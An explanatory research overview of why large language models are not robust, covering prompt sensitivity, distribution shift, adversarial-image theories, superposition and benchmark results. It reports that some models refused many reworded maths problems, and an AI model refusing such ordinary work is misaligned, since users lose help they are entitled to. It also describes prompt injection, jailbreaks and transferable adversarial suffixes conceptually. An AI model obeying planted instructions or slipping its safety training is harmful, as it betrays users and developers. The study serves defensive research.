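# Why Large Language Models Are Not Robust: Gaps in the Theory and Open Research Problems

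## What is a non-robust language model, and what do surveys say is not understood?

A large language model is robust to the extent that it still behaves correctly, and as its developers intended, when its input changes in a way that should not matter or comes from an unfamiliar source. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and software agents that write code or browse the web. They answer many hard questions well, but a change of punctuation can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a determined user can sometimes get a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers have measured such failures for years and still do not agree on why they happen.

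### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

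Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both follow questions in web documents. This training objective does not require the model to give the same answer to two phrasings of a question.

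Later training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with good replies. Then people or other models compare its replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. Safety training, part of this process, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests by making words of refusal more probable after certain inputs. It doesn't add a separate rule that inspects requests, and the model generates a refusal token by token, like any other reply.

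### A definition with a choice inside it

*Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), formally defines robustness as the degree to which the output $f(x)$ of a model $f$ remains stable or correct when the input $x$ undergoes a perturbation $\delta$ or comes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_{test}$ that differs from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}_{train}$.

The "or" between stable and correct matters. A model that gives the same wrong answer to twenty phrasings of a question is perfectly stable. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps two quantities apart. One records how little the distribution of outputs moves under small changes to the input. The other concerns attacks:

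$$\mathrm{AdvRobustness}(f)=1-\sup_{a\in\mathfrak{A}}\mathrm{Risk}(a,f)$$

Here $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of attacks considered, Risk is the expected damage from a given attack, and the supremum is the risk from the worst attack.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, put both concerns into a single formula. Slightly simplified, it reads:

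$$\min_\theta \max_{\epsilon\in\Delta}\Big( L(f(X),Y)+\alpha\,L(f(X'),Y')+\beta\,d\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big)$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the original inputs and correct answers, and $X'$ and $Y'$ are their counterparts after a change $\epsilon$. $L$ measures how wrong the model is, and $d$ measures how much its behaviour differs between the two inputs, for instance by KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The maximum selects the most damaging change from an allowed set $\Delta$, and the minimum selects the weights $\theta$ that perform best under that change. Raising $\beta$ places more emphasis on consistency, and raising $\alpha$ places more on correct answers for the changed input.

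Most of the difficulty comes from two things the formula doesn't specify, which are the changes that count ($\Delta$) and the right answer after a change ($Y'$).

### Rewording, shift and attack

Kumar and Mishra list seven dimensions of robustness, including resistance to typing errors and fairness under pressure. A coarser division, based on where the change comes from, is enough for explanation.

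Harmless rewording can make a language model's answers worse, and so can changes in spacing or capital letters. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older result in which Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45.48 points higher with the best. The problem has probably eased since then. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that prompt sensitivity falls as models within a family get larger, and that almost all instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than their base models. But instruction-tuned models still do worse on valid phrasings that were missing from their tuning data.

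*Distribution shift* occurs when an unaltered input comes from a source that the training data covered poorly. For example, Kumar and Mishra report that models consistently do better on datasets from the United States than on datasets from Chile, which they attribute to unbalanced training data. Researchers distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs look different, from concept shift, where the relation between input and right answer changes. A new dialect would be covariate shift, while a change in the law would be concept shift for a model that answers legal questions.

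An *adversarial input* is one that someone chooses to make the model fail. In a prompt injection, for example, a stranger plants an instruction on a web page, and an assistant summarising the page carries it out. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report (2026), puts the success rate of such attacks at about 50% when the attacker has ten attempts. Success rates had been declining before then, according to an earlier update to the International AI Safety Report (2025). In a jailbreak, the attacker, usually the user, tries to get past the model's safety training.

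### Why one theory may not cover all three

There is a decent case that these failures share a cause. Kumar and Mishra attribute adversarial failures to spurious correlations and brittle statistical dependencies, poor performance on unfamiliar data to spurious correlations, and sensitivity to wording to superficial cues in the prompt. These explanations are all close to the idea of a shortcut, a superficial pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on a shortcut will make errors when a paraphrase removes the pattern, new data lack it, or an attacker inserts it on purpose.

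A model can be reliable on average and still fail in the worst case. If it fails on one phrasing in a million, ordinary users will hardly ever notice. But an attacker who finds that phrasing succeeds every time, and if such a success counts as damage of 1, the model's adversarial robustness under the formula above is zero. Repeated attempts also help attackers, though to a lesser degree. If ten prompt injection attempts were independent and each had about a 7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time.

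This matters because the theory now being developed is mostly about averages. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real science of neural networks is emerging, one that describes coarse aggregate statistics and aims for accurate average-case predictions rather than rigorous worst-case bounds. Such a theory might work well for rewording and distribution shift but help little with jailbreaks. Although Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic, they expect that working up to large language models will take considerable time.

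The right answer also means something different in each case. After a harmless rewording, it is the same answer as before. Under distribution shift, Zhang and colleagues accept either the correct answer for the new data or an admission that the model does not know. For jailbreaks, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that harmful output should never occur, whatever the input. That removes any natural limit on $\Delta$. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers can cap the change to each pixel, and Rando and colleagues add that the field has neither solved nor fully understood that easier problem.

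Failures also differ in when they become possible during training. A base model is already sensitive to wording, generally more so than its instruction-tuned version, but it has no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat. Later training tends to reduce sensitivity to wording while adding the safety behaviour that jailbreaks defeat. A theory of next-token prediction alone could not account for both failures.

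None of this rules out a common cause. Shortcuts may explain why weak spots exist, and something else may explain why attackers can find them so easily.

### What the surveys list as open

Kumar and Mishra end with five challenges. Many promising defences, especially those that train a model on attacks against itself, need so much computing power that they may not scale to the largest models. Making a model more robust often makes it less useful. Tests cover too few kinds of failure at once and work poorly on free-form text. Results on fixed tests may not carry over to real deployment, where data keep shifting and new threats appear. The fifth challenge is theoretical understanding, and the others partly depend on it. Without some account of why a defence works, it is hard to say in advance whether it will scale or how much less useful it will make the model.

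Within theory, they name four things that lack a proper explanation, of which shortcut learning is the best described. In one standard test, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and models often learn to treat words such as "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction. There are many such examples, but no account of why training settles on a shortcut when a more general rule would also fit the data, or of which shortcut it will settle on. Simon and colleagues list a popular answer, that neural networks favour simple functions, among their open problems. Theorists have characterised this bias precisely only in highly specific settings, and it is unclear whether "simple" should refer to the shortest program, the smallest circuit, the size of the weights or something else.

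Less is known about how architecture affects robustness. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, whereas a dense model uses all its weights for every token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compared the two designs on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found every mixture-of-experts model more sensitive to the prompt than the dense models, across families that included Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Olmo. The pattern is consistent, but it comes from a single benchmark. Models of the two designs can also differ in how their developers trained them, so the routing may not be the cause.

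The list also includes the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that can accompany training on human preferences. Kumar and Mishra think this loss might extend to performance on unfamiliar data, which would mean a trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

The last question is why certain defences work. Rando and colleagues are blunter than the survey and consider current defences ad hoc, whether they train on known attacks, disturb the network's internal state during training, add an outside classifier or randomly alter the input. None yields a system whose security anyone can formally quantify, and the first evaluations of some overstated their strength.

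Other surveys give theory a lower priority. Zhang and colleagues recommend, among other things, uniform benchmarks and more efficient defences within two years, and better forms of adversarial training and defences that are "explainable" and transferable within five. They list a theory of adversarial robustness only among the long-term goals. This order is a little odd, because it is not obvious how one would explain a defence without at least part of the theory. Ma, Gao and colleagues wrote *Safety at Scale*, a survey of more than two hundred pages that also covers image models and agents. In the summary of their open challenges, they stress comprehensive safety evaluation, scalable defences and sustainable data practices, but not theory.

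*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, January 2026) surveys the theory of language models from data preparation to evaluation. It lists "Is robust alignment mathematically achievable?" as one of two fundamental problems for the alignment stage. The problem is whether anyone can guarantee that a model will not behave harmfully, or whether its probabilistic nature makes such a guarantee impossible. The survey cites partial results, including proofs about the limits of safety training and accounts of how easily further training undoes it. Gan, Ren and colleagues doubt that the odd phenomena of large models will fit easily into a single framework.

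On the practical side, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the main challenge as reducing attack success rates, and it warns that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model before its release, regularly misses failures. Rando and colleagues doubt that the field is making meaningful progress at all. Their doubt is compatible with the falling success rates for prompt injection, because testers can only measure a rate against the attacks they try, and Rando and colleagues complain that nobody has settled which attacks should count.

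### What an explanation has to do

There are many partial accounts, so it helps to decide first what would make one good. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) contrast narrow hypotheses, devised to fit one puzzling result, with broad theories that also apply to other cases. Two explanations can be equally accurate but differ greatly in whether they help anyone build a better model. The paper focuses on curiosities such as grokking, in which a small network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Grokking hardly ever occurs in practice, but failures of robustness do, so even a narrow explanation of one of them could be useful. Simon and colleagues ask much the same of a mature theory, which they say should make predictions that experiments can check, be useful to engineers, and be explicit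 about where it stops applying.

An explanation of why a model is not robust should predict failures that nobody has yet observed, predict which defences will work, and specify what result would show it to be false. For example, the claim that a model failed because it relied on a shortcut fits almost any failure after the fact, but it becomes an explanation once someone names the cue beforehand. If a model treats negation as a sign of contradiction, it should make errors on contradictions that contain no negation and on compatible sentences that do, including sentences no tester has tried. Training on data in which negation no longer goes with contradiction should fix these errors, while training on more data with the old pattern should not. If the errors persist after the model has learned from the corrected data and stopped responding to the cue, the explanation is wrong, at least for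 that model.

Theories of jailbreaks are harder to test because there is no agreed list of cues to remove. Such a theory should still predict that a particular kind of attack will fail or that a particular defence will hold, and its proponents should abandon or narrow it if the prediction is wrong.

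## How much of the theory of adversarial images applies to text?

Most of the theory of adversarial inputs comes from work on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet the network assigns it to the wrong class with high confidence. Researchers offered several explanations for this between 2014 and 2021. These explanations all predate ChatGPT and concern pictures or abstract points in space, so they are historical background for language models. People still use them to explain jailbreaks, and some apply much better than others.

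### Small changes that add up

An early guess was that deep networks are extremely non-linear and therefore erratic between their training examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite. Take a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers in an input. If an attacker may change each number by at most $e$, the most damaging choice is to push every number in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then moves by

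$$e\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

Suppose every weight has an absolute size of 0.1 and $e$ is 0.01. The attack moves the score by 0.1 when $d=100$ and by 10 when $d=10{,}000$, although the limit on each number is the same. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out, so they would typically move the score by only 0.01 when $d=100$ and 0.1 when $d=10{,}000$. The score of an ordinary input also grows with $d$, but more slowly than the attack's effect. If the input's numbers are about 1 in size and their signs are unrelated to the weights, its score is typically around 1 when $d=100$, where the attack shifts it by about a tenth, and around 10 when $d=10{,}000$, where the attack can cancel it entirely.

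Real networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the slope of a network's error at each picture and moved every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increased the error. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures. With two kinds of random noise added during training, the error rates were still 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The arithmetic above predicts this difference, since random noise rarely lines up with the weights.

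Linearity alone does not explain adversarial images. Many networks divide their input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If linearity were the whole explanation, a picture and its adversarial counterpart should share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that the networks were less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Still, the slope at the original picture is often a good enough guide for an attacker.

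### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the cause in the data. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho$ for some $\rho>0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

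$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary inputs but stops being reliable when an adversary makes small changes to the input. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a classifier will use such features even when people can't see them.

In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a random target class for each picture. They altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the target class, then changed the label to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures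 correctly, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original set and 10% for random guessing.

A little of that accuracy might come from visible features that the perturbation also strengthened. In a harder version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave every picture of one class the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy on the normal test was still 43.7%, so the tiny perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

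This may also explain why attacks *transfer*, so that a picture made to fool one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures, and the original attack most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

They did not claim that every adversarial image works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks on non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are. It argues that a model should be able to learn a good general representation from truly useful features, as it can from natural image features.

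### Geometry, data and size

A third family of explanations needs no details about the network. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied points on a high-dimensional sphere and proved a bound that links a classifier's error rate to the average distance from a point to the nearest error. The bound holds for any model. It rests on concentration of measure, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines through the function

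$$\alpha(\varepsilon)=\sup\{1-\mu(A_\varepsilon):\mu(A)\ge 1/2\}$$

Here $A$ is any set with probability at least half under $\mu$, and $A_\varepsilon$ is the set of all points within distance $\varepsilon$ of $A$. In many high-dimensional spaces, the probability outside $A_\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially fast. Even a fairly small set of errors can therefore lie close to almost every input.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) instead stresses that natural data occupy a thin surface inside a much larger space. A classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just off it, and many directions lead off the surface. Real pictures are much more structured than points spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration probably does not explain practical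 adversarial examples by itself.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a simple model with two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. One training example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, but good accuracy under attack can require a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt d$. No training method or network design removes this gap, though its size depends on how the data are distributed (see the survey *It Is All About Data*, 2023).

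A network needs roughly $n$ parameters to fit $n$ examples exactly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that fitting them smoothly, so that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output, takes about $d$ times as many, where $d$ is the count of numbers in each input. For the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, a condition closely related to concentration of measure. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker bound without that assumption. It shows that the steepest slope of a network with $p$ parameters must be at least of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the extra factor of $d$.

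### What changes when the input is text

The theory of adversarial images assumes that a small change to the input doesn't change the right answer. This holds for images when no pixel changes by more than a barely visible amount, because the picture still shows the same thing. But a small change to a text can change its meaning, and with it the right answer.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so the smallest possible change adds, removes or replaces a whole token, which can greatly alter the meaning. Inserting "not" into "you should take this drug with alcohol" reverses the advice, while a good paraphrase may replace nearly every word and leave the advice intact. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. Researchers can instead use another model to score how similar the meanings are, but the score will reflect any errors that model makes.

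Text also differs from images in length. A picture given to a classifier has a fixed number of pixels, but an attacker can often add as much text to a prompt as the model will accept. Failures are also harder to identify. Anyone can check whether a classifier's answer changed, because it is one of a few classes, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's free-text answer counts as a failure. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) warns that weaker automatic judges greatly overestimate how often jailbreaks transfer.

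Researchers commonly get around the first difficulty by perturbing embeddings much as they would perturb pixels. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a language model converts each token before doing anything else. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) perturbed the embeddings of GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters. Its embeddings have 768 numbers per token, so a text of 100 tokens has 76,800, more than enough for small changes to add up. The attack cut the probability that the model gave to the correct next token by a factor of about five (geometric mean). After adversarial training, the factor was about 1.4.

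The image attack has a good counterpart inside a language model, where an attacker perturbs the numbers that represent tokens, and linearity remains a plausible part of the explanation there. But the perturbed numbers generally won't match any real token, so no user could type the input that produces them. An attacker restricted to text has to replace one token with another. The slope at the original token may help identify a promising replacement, but it doesn't reliably predict the replacement's effect.

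### Which of the older explanations survive

Concentration of measure also has a version for sequences. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* includes product spaces among its examples, and these cover sequences of independently drawn tokens, with distance measured as the number of tokens changed. By McDiarmid's inequality, if a model errs on 1% of sequences of length $n$, at least 99% of all sequences lie within about $3\sqrt n$ token changes of an error. That is 30% of the tokens in a text of 100 tokens, which is a large edit, but only 3% in a text of 10,000.

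The figure is only an illustration and does not by itself explain why long inputs are risky, because the tokens of real text depend heavily on one another. The theorem also guarantees a nearby mistake without guaranteeing that the right answer is the same there. For images, the right answer almost always stays the same after a small change, but the nearest error in text may have a different meaning or none at all. The picture of a thin surface applies to text a little better, since most token sequences are gibberish that no training text resembles, and some adversarial text is gibberish too. However, it explains little about jailbreaks in fluent prose.

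The results on data and parameters have no usable counterpart for text yet. Repeating Schmidt and colleagues' calculation for language would require specifying how texts are distributed and which changes to them are allowed. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem has a more basic problem, because it is about networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. A language model usually cannot do this, since many different words can follow the same opening and even an ideal model would have to spread its probability over them. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the theorem from squared error to the kinds of loss used in classification, but this does not remove the problem of fit. Robustness to changes in text may still require more data and larger models, but these theorems do not establish that.

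Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features has the strongest case for applying to text, mainly because of the evidence on transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) examined models that read both pictures and text. Earlier studies had found that a picture optimised to jailbreak one such model hardly ever works on another, even if the attacker optimises it against eight models at once. Text jailbreaks did transfer, especially between models built on the same family of language model. The paper suggests that this is because the models learned from text, whereas a picture reaches the language model more like a disturbance of its internal state. This fits the non-robust features account well, because the models share patterns in the data but need not encode them in the same internal coordinates.

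*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* adds that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer when it works strongly on the first model and when the two models represent inputs similarly. Training one model on harmless answers from a target also made attacks transfer better, which is stronger evidence for the role of similarity than a correlation alone. But *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that adversarial strings optimised on a Llama 3.2 model transferred better to a Qwen model with weaker safety training than the other way round. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. The strength of the target's safety training probably matters as well.

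*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked directly for shared patterns by comparing the internal features that adversarial strings from different models activate. It used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features both strings activate divided by the number that either activates. The average was 0.36 between adversarial strings and 0.09 between those strings and random text. This suggests that the adversarial strings share patterns, but some of the overlap may arise only because strings produced by the same kind of optimisation look alike.

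None of these studies repeats the decisive step of the image experiment, which was to train a new model only on the perturbations and show that what it learned also held for ordinary data. Shortcuts are probably the closest equivalent in text, although a person can usually see the cue once someone points it out.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

A newer proposal concerns how networks store information. A feature here is a property that the network represents, such as "is written in French", and researchers usually picture it as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. *Superposition* means that a network represents more than $m$ features, so some of their directions must overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires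 that some decoder can still recover the features. Two features can share a single dimension with almost no loss if each is rarely active and the decoder is non-linear.

The cost is interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature $j$ as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

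where $h$ is the internal state, $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $v_i$ is its direction. On ordinary inputs few features are active and the sum stays small. Now suppose an attacker finds 1,000 features that each overlap with the target by 0.05 and activates each by 0.02. Together they add 1 to the reading, as if the target feature itself were fully present. This is the arithmetic of the linear explanation again, moved inside the network, and superposition determines which directions are dangerous.

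Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, so they relied on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break internal activity down into a small number of active features. The internal activity of robust versions of ResNet18 was easier to reconstruct from these features, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

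Stevinson and colleagues got clearer results in a synthetic classification task. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The rate at which attacks transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks' features into the same arrangement. In image classifiers, they measured how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes that were neither its source nor its target. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when they forced the information through two dimensions and 0.16 when they used ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

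This account can also incorporate the older one. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built toy data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. A network with fewer features to store has less overlap between them. But the strong features were 30 times the size of the weak ones, so the setup nearly guaranteed this result.

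Adversarial training sometimes increases superposition, which is evidence against a simple version of the theory. If superposition causes vulnerability, the training should always reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training up to doubled the effective number of features in image classifiers with two classes, while making the networks more robust. With ten classes, it cut the number by as much as 60%, and larger networks were more likely to gain features than small ones. The total amount of superposition therefore cannot determine robustness, although the way the features overlap still might.

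Superposition has one clear advantage over the image theories when applied to text, because it does not depend on a small change to the input. An unusual combination of words could activate features that are never active together in ordinary text. Language models certainly have to represent more features than they have dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens from an internal state of 4,096 dimensions.

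It is less clear whether attackers exploit this. Elimadi's adversarially trained GPT-2 Small had 26% fewer active features than the standard version on a task that both did equally well. This agrees with the theory, but the training perturbed embeddings, not text. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Signal in the Noise*. They found pairs of features in two small models that had unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Then they put text that activates one feature of a pair in front of a prompt and checked whether words related to the other became more likely. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, place names entered the 30 most likely next words 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% with random text. Science words did so 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.2%, but the text had practically no effect on science words in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

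Those shifts in word choice are much smaller than the change in behavior that a jailbreak produces. A stronger test would be to reduce the overlap inside a language model without changing its abilities, then measure whether attacks made of ordinary text became harder. Gorton and Lewis could do the equivalent in their toy networks because they controlled how often each feature appeared in the data, but they had no comparable control even for an image classifier of ordinary size.

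## Why can a harmless change of wording change the answer?

By late 2026 the best language models rarely get an easy question wrong on a single try, but they do worse when they have to answer every version of it correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference with 544 questions on tasks such as counting objects, sorting lists and following simple formatting rules. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that have, for example, different names, a different order of clauses or a rearranged picture. The variants need the same skill and logic as the seed, though the right answer may differ. At least three out of four people solved each seed without tools.

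Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model got question $j$ of a family right $c_j$ times, its score for the family is the chance that four randomly chosen answers to each of the four questions are all right:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

This is a strict measure. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 brings the score down from 1 to 1/3. The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on one try and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Four of the 18 models show the range (all figures in per cent):

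| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

Requiring GPT-6.2 Astra to answer the same question correctly every time barely lowers its score, so it gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Its score falls when it must answer all four versions in a family correctly. If its failures on the four versions were independent, this stricter score would be about 0.975⁴, or 90%, close to its actual score. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one troublesome version, whereas a model that lacked a skill would tend to fail the whole family. Models from different companies often had trouble with the same version. In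 one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one.

Wording accounts for only part of these results, since 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. On families without pictures, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. People got 90.8% of the seeds right on one try, which is lower than the best models, but nobody tested them on the variants.

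### From formatting to typos

The problem used to look much worse. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used a small grammar to generate equivalent prompt formats that differed only in details such as capital letters, spacing, the separator after a heading and the numbering of options. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points of accuracy. For the open model LLaMA-2-13B, the gap reached 76 points on one task. The sensitivity remained with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school maths problems into templates and found that accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell further when the problem contained an irrelevant clause.

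Those models are now obsolete, and results have changed most in mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The frontier models were largely resilient, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

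Spelling errors still lower models' scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, personas and paraphrases to standard benchmarks. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the worst word-level change, such as typos or split words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points and GPT-5's by about 9.3. Both models are about a year old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, lost nothing on average to paraphrase but 21.6 points to padding with characters such as quotation marks.

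Paraphrasing a question often lowers accuracy less than a typing error does. One reason may be that a misspelt word reaches the model as a different sequence of tokens, often one that was rare in training, while a paraphrase uses familiar words. But another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have tidied up the questions and made them easier. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing did cut the accuracy of two small open models on science questions, by 6 to 10 points.

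### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. A common method on multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and counts the most likely one as its answer, without using the model's written reply. Another method searches the reply for a fixed pattern. A new prompt format can change how the model phrases a correct reply, and either method may then mark the model wrong.

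Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and used another language model to judge the replies. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates for Google's Gemma-2 fell from 0.28 under rigid scoring to 0.005 with the judge. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics, a scoring program that recognised equivalent algebraic expressions gave equally stable results, so the instability came from rigid scoring and could be fixed without a language model.

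This is a serious problem for the older results. Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked the probabilities of the options, which is one of the methods in question. The gaps were even larger when they matched the beginning of the reply instead. The 76-point figure probably reflects the scoring method as much as the model.

But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If one template makes a model miss questions 1 to 10 out of 100 and another makes it miss questions 11 to 20, its accuracy is 90% both times, yet 20 answers have changed between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each of six datasets under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were marked the same under every template, and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% were. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling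 can't explain the differences.

Hua and colleagues read the 73% as evidence of stability. That is fair for ranking models, but less reassuring for someone who asks a question once. Some of the changes on GPQA may also come from models guessing correctly with one wording and incorrectly with another. A language model used as a judge can itself be sensitive to its prompt, and Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) set out to measure this in *JudgeSense*.

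Romanou and colleagues offer a way to count these changes. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. The variance of $Y$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

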